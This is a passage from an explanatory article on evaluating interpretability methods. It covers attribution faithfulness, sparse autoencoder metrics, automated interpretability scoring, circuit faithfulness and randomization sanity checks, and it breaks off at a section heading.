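Suppose a loan applicant sees a complete and linear attribution and wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's score. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate a rule for answering by its probability of being right when the score would rise and its probability of being right when the score would fall, taking the worst case of each over all the models the bank might be using. Guessing always gives a total of 1, whether by tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or by always answering "rise" (1 and 0). They prove that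 no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

Two models with one feature each show why faithfulness metrics can contradict one another. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. The first model is the straight line f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models, but a small increase from the applicant's value raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second.

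The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the relevant behaviours near the applicant with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

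An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of clinical trials whose authors took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That inference isn't valid in general, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

This is a worst-case result, so an attribution could still be informative about most models that people use. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets and found that complete and linear methods can fail there too. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Integrated Gradients generally beat SmoothGrad outside one family of image models, and they suggest that completeness may be one reason to trust it. Completeness guarantees a correct total, so it helps if the question is about moving all the way from the baseline to the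 input. But the same attribution can do badly on a metric that tests small changes.

For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable, because it depends only on how the model behaves near the input. In the one-feature example, the gradient is positive for the first model and negative for the second. How far we can trust the gradient depends on what else we know about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be any polynomial, we cannot tell from its output and gradient at one point whether its output is positive or negative at other points, because some polynomial fits each possible combination of signs. If we know a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and the gradient is nonzero, a small enough step in its direction is guaranteed to raise the output.

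For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They argue that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods once the question is clear. The bank could change only the income on the application, raising it to see whether the score goes up.

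## How are explanations of a language model's internals scored?

The metrics in the last two sections compare an explanation with a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what the parts inside a model do. Much of the early work consisted of people inspecting neurons by hand, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A neuron is one of the many numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

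A modern language model has too many parts for people to inspect each one. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* counts 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and newer methods can split a model into millions of parts. At one minute per part, a million parts would take one person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Researchers can still test a sample of the parts on people, but they need a computed score for the rest.

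### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Single neurons are awkward to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find units that are easier to describe. It takes the model's activations at one layer, which are a list of numbers x, and rewrites them as a longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original list from h:

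h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of h is a feature. (In earlier sections, a feature was a piece of the input, but here it is something computed inside the model.) In the standard design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second discourages the network from using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two.

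*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active on phrases involving a return or a reversal, such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The autoencoders in the study had up to 262,000 features for a single layer.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

The two standard scores for a sparse autoencoder come almost directly from its training goal. The first is L0, the average number of features active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range.

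The second is the share of the model's loss recovered. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A researcher replaces the model's activations x with the reconstruction x̂, lets the model finish its computation, and calculates

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero.

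Suppose these losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The loss recovered is then (2.4 − 10) ÷ (2.0 − 10), or 0.95. This is a high score, but a model with a whole layer of activations set to zero is an easy baseline to beat. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, while a loss of 2.4 means about 9.1%, so the autoencoder has lost a good deal of the information the model used.

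L0 measures simplicity and loss recovered measures faithfulness, but an autoencoder can do well on both without helping anyone understand the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active feature. It would be a lookup table with one entry for each state of the model.

### The automated interpretability score

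Neither score shows whether anyone can say what a feature stands for. For that, researchers use an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description. Paulo and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. A program runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
2. A language model called the explainer receives 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description.
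3. Another language model, the scorer, receives the description and a set of new excerpts, and predicts where the feature is active.
4. The program compares these predictions with the recorded activity.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of score in the research that OpenAI's page summarises, where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. In their method, known as simulation, a scorer predicted how strongly a neuron was active at every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

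Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most descriptions scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no short description, or it may have one that GPT-4 failed to find. OpenAI reports that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 probably missed better descriptions for some of the low-scoring neurons.

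Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper variants that ask the scorer easier questions. They also asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted excerpts, and calculated how closely each score followed the ratings:

| Method | The scorer's task | Cost for 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
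| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are ones where the feature is active | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | None; a small model measures how similar the description and excerpt are | About $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs assume 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B, an open model, as the scorer. Detection costs less than a cent per feature, whereas Liedeker and colleagues paid human raters about £5.40 per explanation.

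The choice of excerpts affects what these tests can detect. EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" and in some other contexts, but not all. The description "stop, but only after don't" is too narrow, while "the word stop" is too broad. If the feature is active on "stop" in every test excerpt, a scorer with the broad description will get them all right. Adding random excerpts barely helps, because few of them contain "stop". The mistake shows up only when an excerpt contains "stop" and the feature is inactive. If half the excerpts were like that, the broad description would do no better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways of choosing excerpts in which the feature is inactive.

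### Agreement with people

The human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study covered 81 features and 700 excerpts. Raters used a four-point scale that ran from descriptions unrelated to the text to descriptions that accounted for the marked tokens. They judged whether a description fitted but did not have to predict anything from it.

Other researchers have since given people the scorer's task. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training sparse autoencoders, includes a user study in which three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features. Their answers matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, and the scores calculated from their answers correlated at 0.74 with the model's scores. The match rate could be high just because most excerpts were easy, so the correlation is probably more informative.

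*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes a similar test with five medical experts and a model that retrieves medical texts. The researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, and the experts' averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. This suggests that high-scoring descriptions make sense to specialists, but it can't show that the experts would have found low-scoring ones less useful, because they never saw any.

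In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were. After the ratings and the automated scores were converted to pass or fail, the scores matched one rater's judgments on 38 features and the other's on 37. Both raters already worked on interpretability, so they may have been unusually good at reading such descriptions.

All these samples are small. They support the claim that people and language models largely agree on whether a description matches a piece of text, at least for the kinds of feature tested.

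### Does a language model count as a test subject?

Automated interpretability scoring uses no human participants, so it fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of functionally-grounded evaluation. But the procedure looks much more like forward simulation, except that a language model replaces the human participant and predicts one internal feature of the model being explained instead of its output.

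The score therefore depends on the assumption that the language model uses a description roughly as a person would. The model might instead know a technical term that the intended reader doesn't, or find the answer without using the description. Counting rules doesn't require this assumption. A rule count is also the same on any computer, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models gave lower scores.

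In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the second problem is a real risk. He examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 from Neuronpedia, a public library of features and their descriptions. In 91.3% of the excerpts where the feature was active, the most active token was exactly in the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models originally given the tests scored 0.838.

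The language models evidently didn't exploit this shortcut fully, and may not have used it at all. But if a model can pass a test without the description, passing is weak evidence that the description is good. The descriptions did help on excerpts that Chen built without the position cue. One scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's real activity when it received the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

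### Whether the score stays the same

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter much. They measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score on one run says almost nothing about its score on the next. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero.) They obtained these values for an autoencoder trained on Apertus-8B, an open language model:

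| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Language model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of excerpts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study, was the least stable in three of the four rows. Scores may reasonably change when the text comes from a different source, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. The last row is more worrying because all the excerpts came from the same collection. That collection had only 320,000 tokens, compared with Paulo and colleagues' 10 million, so scores based on more text might be steadier.

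Averages over many features are much more stable than scores for single features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran *SAEBench*'s version of the score five times on the same autoencoder. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. By his estimate, a difference of about 0.016 between two autoencoders is unlikely to be noise. A developer can therefore compare two autoencoders scored the same way, but someone looking up a single feature shouldn't put much weight on its score.

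Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests, the autoencoder's design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores. In the case where it reached 11%, the source of the text accounted for 50%.

### When a feature is active and what it does

A description can predict perfectly when a feature is active and still leave out what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The standard scores can't distinguish between these two functions.

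*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests both kinds of claim. One test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts its description covers and on no others. The other changes the neuron's activity and checks whether the model behaves as though the described concept had changed. The researchers applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and there was little sign that the neurons had the effects the descriptions implied.

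Paulo and colleagues also propose a score for a feature's effects on what the model writes. They change the feature while the model writes and measure how much easier it becomes for another language model to guess the feature's description from the resulting text. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, scores for effects had a slight negative correlation with scores based on activating text, so a researcher who discards features with low fuzzing scores may lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

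### Do sparsity and reconstruction predict usefulness?

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* partly because researchers were judging new autoencoders mainly by how well they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. They trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, including these:

- **Sparse probing.** The program finds the feature that best identifies a known concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how well it classifies new texts.
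- **Spurious correlation removal.** The program trains a classifier that confuses a person's profession with their gender. It then removes the features most closely associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions.
- **RAVEL.** The program tries to change one fact and leave related facts alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it thinks Parisians speak.

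The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, ranked in the middle on sparsity and reconstruction, but in the usual range of sparsity it was the best on five of the eight metrics. As the autoencoders grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, their reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder.

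Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, later audited it and advises against using two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. One is spurious correlation removal, and the other measures whether removing the features for one profession leaves the model's representation of other professions intact. At one setting, autoencoders scored worse on both metrics the longer they trained. On artificial data, where Chanin knew the correct features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

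Other metrics still support the finding that the rankings differ, including sparse probing, which did fairly well in the audit. But sparse probing is mainly a diagnostic test. The evidence in *SAEBench* that sparsity and reconstruction fail to predict other computed scores is stronger than its evidence that they fail to predict usefulness in real work.

### Comparisons with simple methods

One way to test an autoencoder's usefulness is to compare it with a simpler method that does the same job. Chanin cites three such comparisons from 2025, and the autoencoders performed worse in all of them.

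In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect known concepts in a model's activations. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data was scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have expected a small set of meaningful features to help in these conditions.

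*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model, which means pushing its output towards a chosen concept. Autoencoder features did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than difference-in-means, which steers along the direction found by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results for autoencoders on a safety-related detection task.

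Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder features with ordinary neurons in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study model internals. They hypothesized that a model answers multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter there. To find where the model stores the position, they copied selected features from one question to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. On Gemma-2, a Google model, this worked 54% of the time with autoencoder features and 63% with ordinary neurons, averaged over layers. A method trained to find the position reached 76%.

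These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect or control concepts that people can already name. But an autoencoder finds features without labels, so it might reveal a concept nobody expected, whereas logistic regression and difference-in-means need labelled examples of a concept someone has thought to look for. None of these comparisons tests that use, which is harder to score because there is no list of unexpected concepts to check against.

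### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it, which means replacing those parts' activations with values that shouldn't help with the task.

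Mueller and colleagues define the circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component has been ablated. If the right answer is "Mary" and m is 4.0 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for the fully ablated model, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

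A circuit can score above 1 because some components push the model towards the wrong answer. Leaving them out might raise the preference to 4.8 and the faithfulness to 1.2. This is fine if the researcher only wants to find components that help the model answer correctly, but not if the circuit is meant to explain everything the model does with the sentence. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both based on measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The first is the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model.

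Wang and colleagues, who introduced the Mary and John task, also asked for two other properties. (Completeness here has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions in the last section.)

- **Completeness.** If we remove any group of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model, the two should still perform about equally well.
- **Minimality.** Every component in the circuit should matter, at least after some group of the others has been removed.

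To apply these tests to the earlier model 0.8 × max(x1, x2) + 0.1 × x3, we treat the three inputs as components. With all three on, the output is 0.9. The circuit {x1} gives 0.8 on its own, so it looks quite faithful. But if we remove x1 from both, the full model still gives 0.9 and the circuit gives 0, so the circuit is far from complete. The circuit {x1, x2} is much closer to complete, because its output stays within 0.1 of the full model's whichever of its components we remove from both. It also passes the minimality test, because although removing x1 alone changes nothing, removing it after x2 lowers the circuit's output from 0.8 to 0.

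These tests handle redundancy better than comprehensiveness did, but they require a lot of computation. A circuit with 26 components has about 67 million possible groups to remove, so researchers can check only some of them. Mueller and colleagues' curves avoid this problem by giving higher scores to methods that reach high faithfulness with few connections. However, the curves don't test completeness, and their version of minimality is only useful for comparing methods.

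### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers can ablate a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on a different sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to such choices, including ones that look unimportant. They argue that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

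The ablation partly defines the task. Suppose a researcher takes the replacement values from a sentence in which Mary gives the apple to John. Both names still appear, so a component that only records which names are present needn't be in the circuit. If the replacement sentence mentions two other people, that information disappears unless the circuit includes the component. A circuit without that component could pass the first test and fail the second, and both results would be correct. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by fixing the replacement sentence for every example in their benchmark, which makes scores comparable but doesn't show that they picked the right task.

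Mueller and colleagues' results also show how much it helps to search for a circuit with the same kind of ablation later used to score it. One fast search method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. On GPT-2 and the Mary and John task, the area between its curve and 1 was 0.03 when it searched with replacement sentences and 0.29 when it searched with averages, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. This is roughly what we would expect, because they always used replacement sentences for scoring.

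They also tested the method on a model trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether it found the right connections. The version that used averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The large advantage on GPT-2 may therefore have come mostly from the match between search and scoring. This test used only one small model, so it doesn't show that averages are better in general.

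### Using the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues propose a way to measure understanding without a person or a language model as a judge. They try to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some percentage, and treat a shorter proof as a sign of more understanding.

Suppose a small model has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible four-number lists, and we can prove how accurate the model is by running it on all of them. That proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the model works. To shorten it, we need a fact about the model's internals that covers many lists at once, for example that the model always gives more weight to larger numbers.

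A proof must also be tight: the accuracy it guarantees must be close to the model's real accuracy. Otherwise, the best proof would be a very short one showing only that accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small models trained for this kind of task. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful understanding led to tighter guarantees.

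The method is hard to extend to large language models, mainly because any explanation of a real network leaves small errors without an obvious pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Even if the method worked on large models, the measure would not show whether a person understands them. A short proof shows that some person or program has found structure in the model, but a computer can check a proof that no person can follow. A person can also understand a model's main strategy without being able to prove anything about it.

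### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The obvious way to test an interpretability method under this definition is to see whether it helps with such goals. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), having become less hopeful about fully reverse-engineering networks. They proposed trying the simplest method that might work first and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

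The comparisons with simple methods are the best argument for this proposal. For several years, researchers improved the sparsity and reconstruction of their autoencoders, but they could not see from either score that logistic regression would detect known concepts better.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends full understanding as a goal. One reason to keep that goal is that practical tasks cover only the situations somebody has thought to test. OpenAI similarly says that its own neuron descriptions could fail badly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism that produces it. Someone who knew the mechanism might be able to predict what the model would do on such text. A researcher could test this claim by holding back some unfamiliar situations and asking for predictions.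 The argument gives a reason to care about mechanisms, but it doesn't show that current methods find them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' exemption for scientific work on model internals is reasonable up to a point, because a biologist doesn't have to cure a disease to learn how a cell works. But the exemption leaves this work without an agreed test, and researchers who rely on it still need some way to check whether an explanation of a model is true.

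A practical task can also leave out human understanding. A program can steer a model with difference-in-means and score well without anyone learning how the model represents the concept. That may be enough if the goal is to control the model, but showing that people understand the model better requires someone to do the task better with the explanation than without it.

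## How can a metric be checked before any human study?

Researchers have compared few of the scores in the last four sections with what people understand, and many apply to methods too new to justify a human study. But researchers can learn something about a metric without one by trying it where part of the answer is already known. One option is a control with little or nothing to explain, where a good score is a warning sign. Another is a planted ground truth, where researchers build the data or the model to have a known explanation.

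### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a control for heatmaps. Everything a classifier has learned is in its weights. If we replace the weights with random numbers, the classifier can only guess, and a heatmap that depends on what it learned should change. Their test works as follows:

1. A program makes a heatmap of an image with the trained network.
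2. It replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and makes the heatmap again.
3. It does the same to the layer before, and continues until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, it calculates how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the network's last layer of image features, passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. This method makes sharper pictures by dropping negative values as it follows the gradient back through the network.

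For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, and the heatmaps were similar when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network had learned nothing about what a handwritten 0 looks like, and it did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, and someone could easily have accepted this as a sensible explanation.

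### Why a faithful heatmap might not change

Several researchers accept that an explanation should depend on the model but doubt that this test measures whether it does.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the similarity between the heatmaps of trained and random networks to the images used in the test. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too because the picture contains nothing else. The two heatmaps could then look alike even if both were correct.

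Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which a trained network has to use a part of the image that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify the object from a particular group. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and both produced different heatmaps for the trained network than for a random one. They conclude that the control, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods. However, they judged these heatmaps by eye, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

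Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. One of its similarity measures multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2 × covariance of A and B + c) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + c)

where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and c is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and we ignore c, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.8 and a covariance of 0 gives 0. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0, so it would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did well.

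Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling the last few layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry information around a scrambled layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after one layer was scrambled, so a faithful explanation should have stayed much the same.

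This objection is not a full defense of guided backpropagation, because the method's heatmaps did not change even when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might justify that result, since a random network can still respond to the only object in a picture.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements. The first reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. It also scrambles the network's layers starting from the input end, so that scrambled layers never receive signals from intact ones. The noisy gradient methods did worse under this test, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in similarity between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.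 Either noise caused only a small part of the gap, or averaging did not remove most of the noise.

The second test doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered the values in a heatmap are, using their entropy, and calculates

score = (entropy with a random network − entropy with the trained network) ÷ entropy with the trained network

The idea is that a random network has no clear reasons for its output, so a faithful explanation of it should be more disordered. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The program that prints random noise would now score about 0, because its output is equally disordered in both cases. But the test assumes that random networks always produce more disordered explanations, and a random network that responds to the only digit in a picture might produce an orderly one.

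### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the same kind of control on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They calculated automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description.

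For the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a clear difference in single-layer models.

They also tested a control with even less structure than a random network, in which they kept the trained model but gave it new random values for each word at each appearance. Scores fell to near chance. A random network, by contrast, gives the word "stop" the same starting values every time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "stop" that is easy to describe. The high scores for random networks therefore seem to come from the regularity of the text, which a random network preserves.

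In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random copies, they generally still responded to only one word or a few. The automated score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues detected it by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity over words, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly over many words.

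A high average automated score is not evidence that the features reveal what the model learned. Heap and colleagues' result doesn't show that the score is wrong about descriptions, since "active on the word stop" can accurately describe a feature in a random network. They also don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. An autoencoder learns when each feature is active and learns the feature's direction, which is the pattern of activations it adds to the reconstruction. They trained some autoencoders with the directions fixed at random, and others with the rules for activation fixed at random. In a milder version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance.

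They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on four standard kinds of score. This is mostly true of the milder version. Its average automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder of the same design. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact leaves related facts unchanged, it did as well as full training or better. With fixed random directions, the RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another design the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

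The milder version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Within that limit, a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Training can therefore move the directions substantially toward real features, so this version's high scores are not strong evidence that the metrics reward random features.

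Sparse probing, which measures how well the best single feature identifies a known concept, fared worse. An autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with 73,728 features in each autoencoder, some will match any given concept by chance.

### Planting the features

A control with nothing to explain can show that a metric gives high scores too easily. To check whether the metric scores the best explanations highest, a researcher needs to know which explanations are best.

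Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in artificial activations, with about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders to learn exactly 3,200 features. They counted a planted feature as found if a learned direction came close enough to it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, reconstruction scores could not distinguish between the four designs, which all captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But one design found 43% of the planted features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

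Chanin used planted features to test other metrics. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 planted features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. He then checked whether each metric ranked the autoencoders in the same order as their similarity to the planted features. Because each autoencoder had room for only 4,096 features, he could also test the metrics on rare features that the autoencoders were not expected to learn, and a good metric should not track quality on those.

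Sparse probing did well. When it used 16 features to detect a combination of planted ones, its rank correlation with true quality was at least 0.82 in two of the tests. On features the autoencoders weren't expected to learn, the correlation was close to zero or negative. The metric that tests whether removing one profession's features leaves other professions intact had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Its correlation was 0.42 on the features the autoencoders weren't expected to learn, the opposite of what a good metric should show.

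Sparse probing thus passed Chanin's test but failed Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with random directions. The two results are compatible because they concern different versions of the metric and different data. A metric can also rank trained autoencoders correctly while scoring a random one too highly. Developers might still use sparse probing to compare two trained autoencoders, but a high score doesn't prove that either has found real features.

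### Networks with a known algorithm

For explanations of circuits, researchers build a known algorithm into the network. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might reverse a list or work out what fraction of the letters so far are x's. Because the compiler chose the weights, researchers know which components carry out each step, and can score a circuit by how many right and wrong connections it includes. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, on two small Tracr networks. ACDC recovered the built-in connections in both.

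Compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks in InterpBench instead of compiling them. During training, a program swaps a component's activation between two inputs and penalises the network unless its output changes as the planted algorithm's would. It also penalises the network if swapping a component outside the circuit has any effect. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researcher still knows the circuit.

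Mueller and colleagues took their model with a known circuit from this collection. The planted circuit was their only independent check on the faithfulness scores that had strongly favoured searching with replacement sentences.

FIND, by Schwettmann and colleagues, tests written descriptions of functions. The functions work on numbers or text, some imitate neurons that respond to a concept, and each comes with a correct description. A language model chooses inputs, looks at the outputs and writes its own description. For many functions, the researchers can turn that description into code and check whether it gives the right outputs. They found that language models often described a function's general behaviour but missed local details, such as a small range of numbers on which it behaves differently.

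FIND helps with a problem in OpenAI's neuron study, where a low score could mean that GPT-4 had missed a good description or that none existed. Every function in FIND has a good description, so a poor result must come from the describer or the scoring. But a function written for a benchmark may be easier or harder to describe than a part of a trained model.

### When the planted answer is wrong

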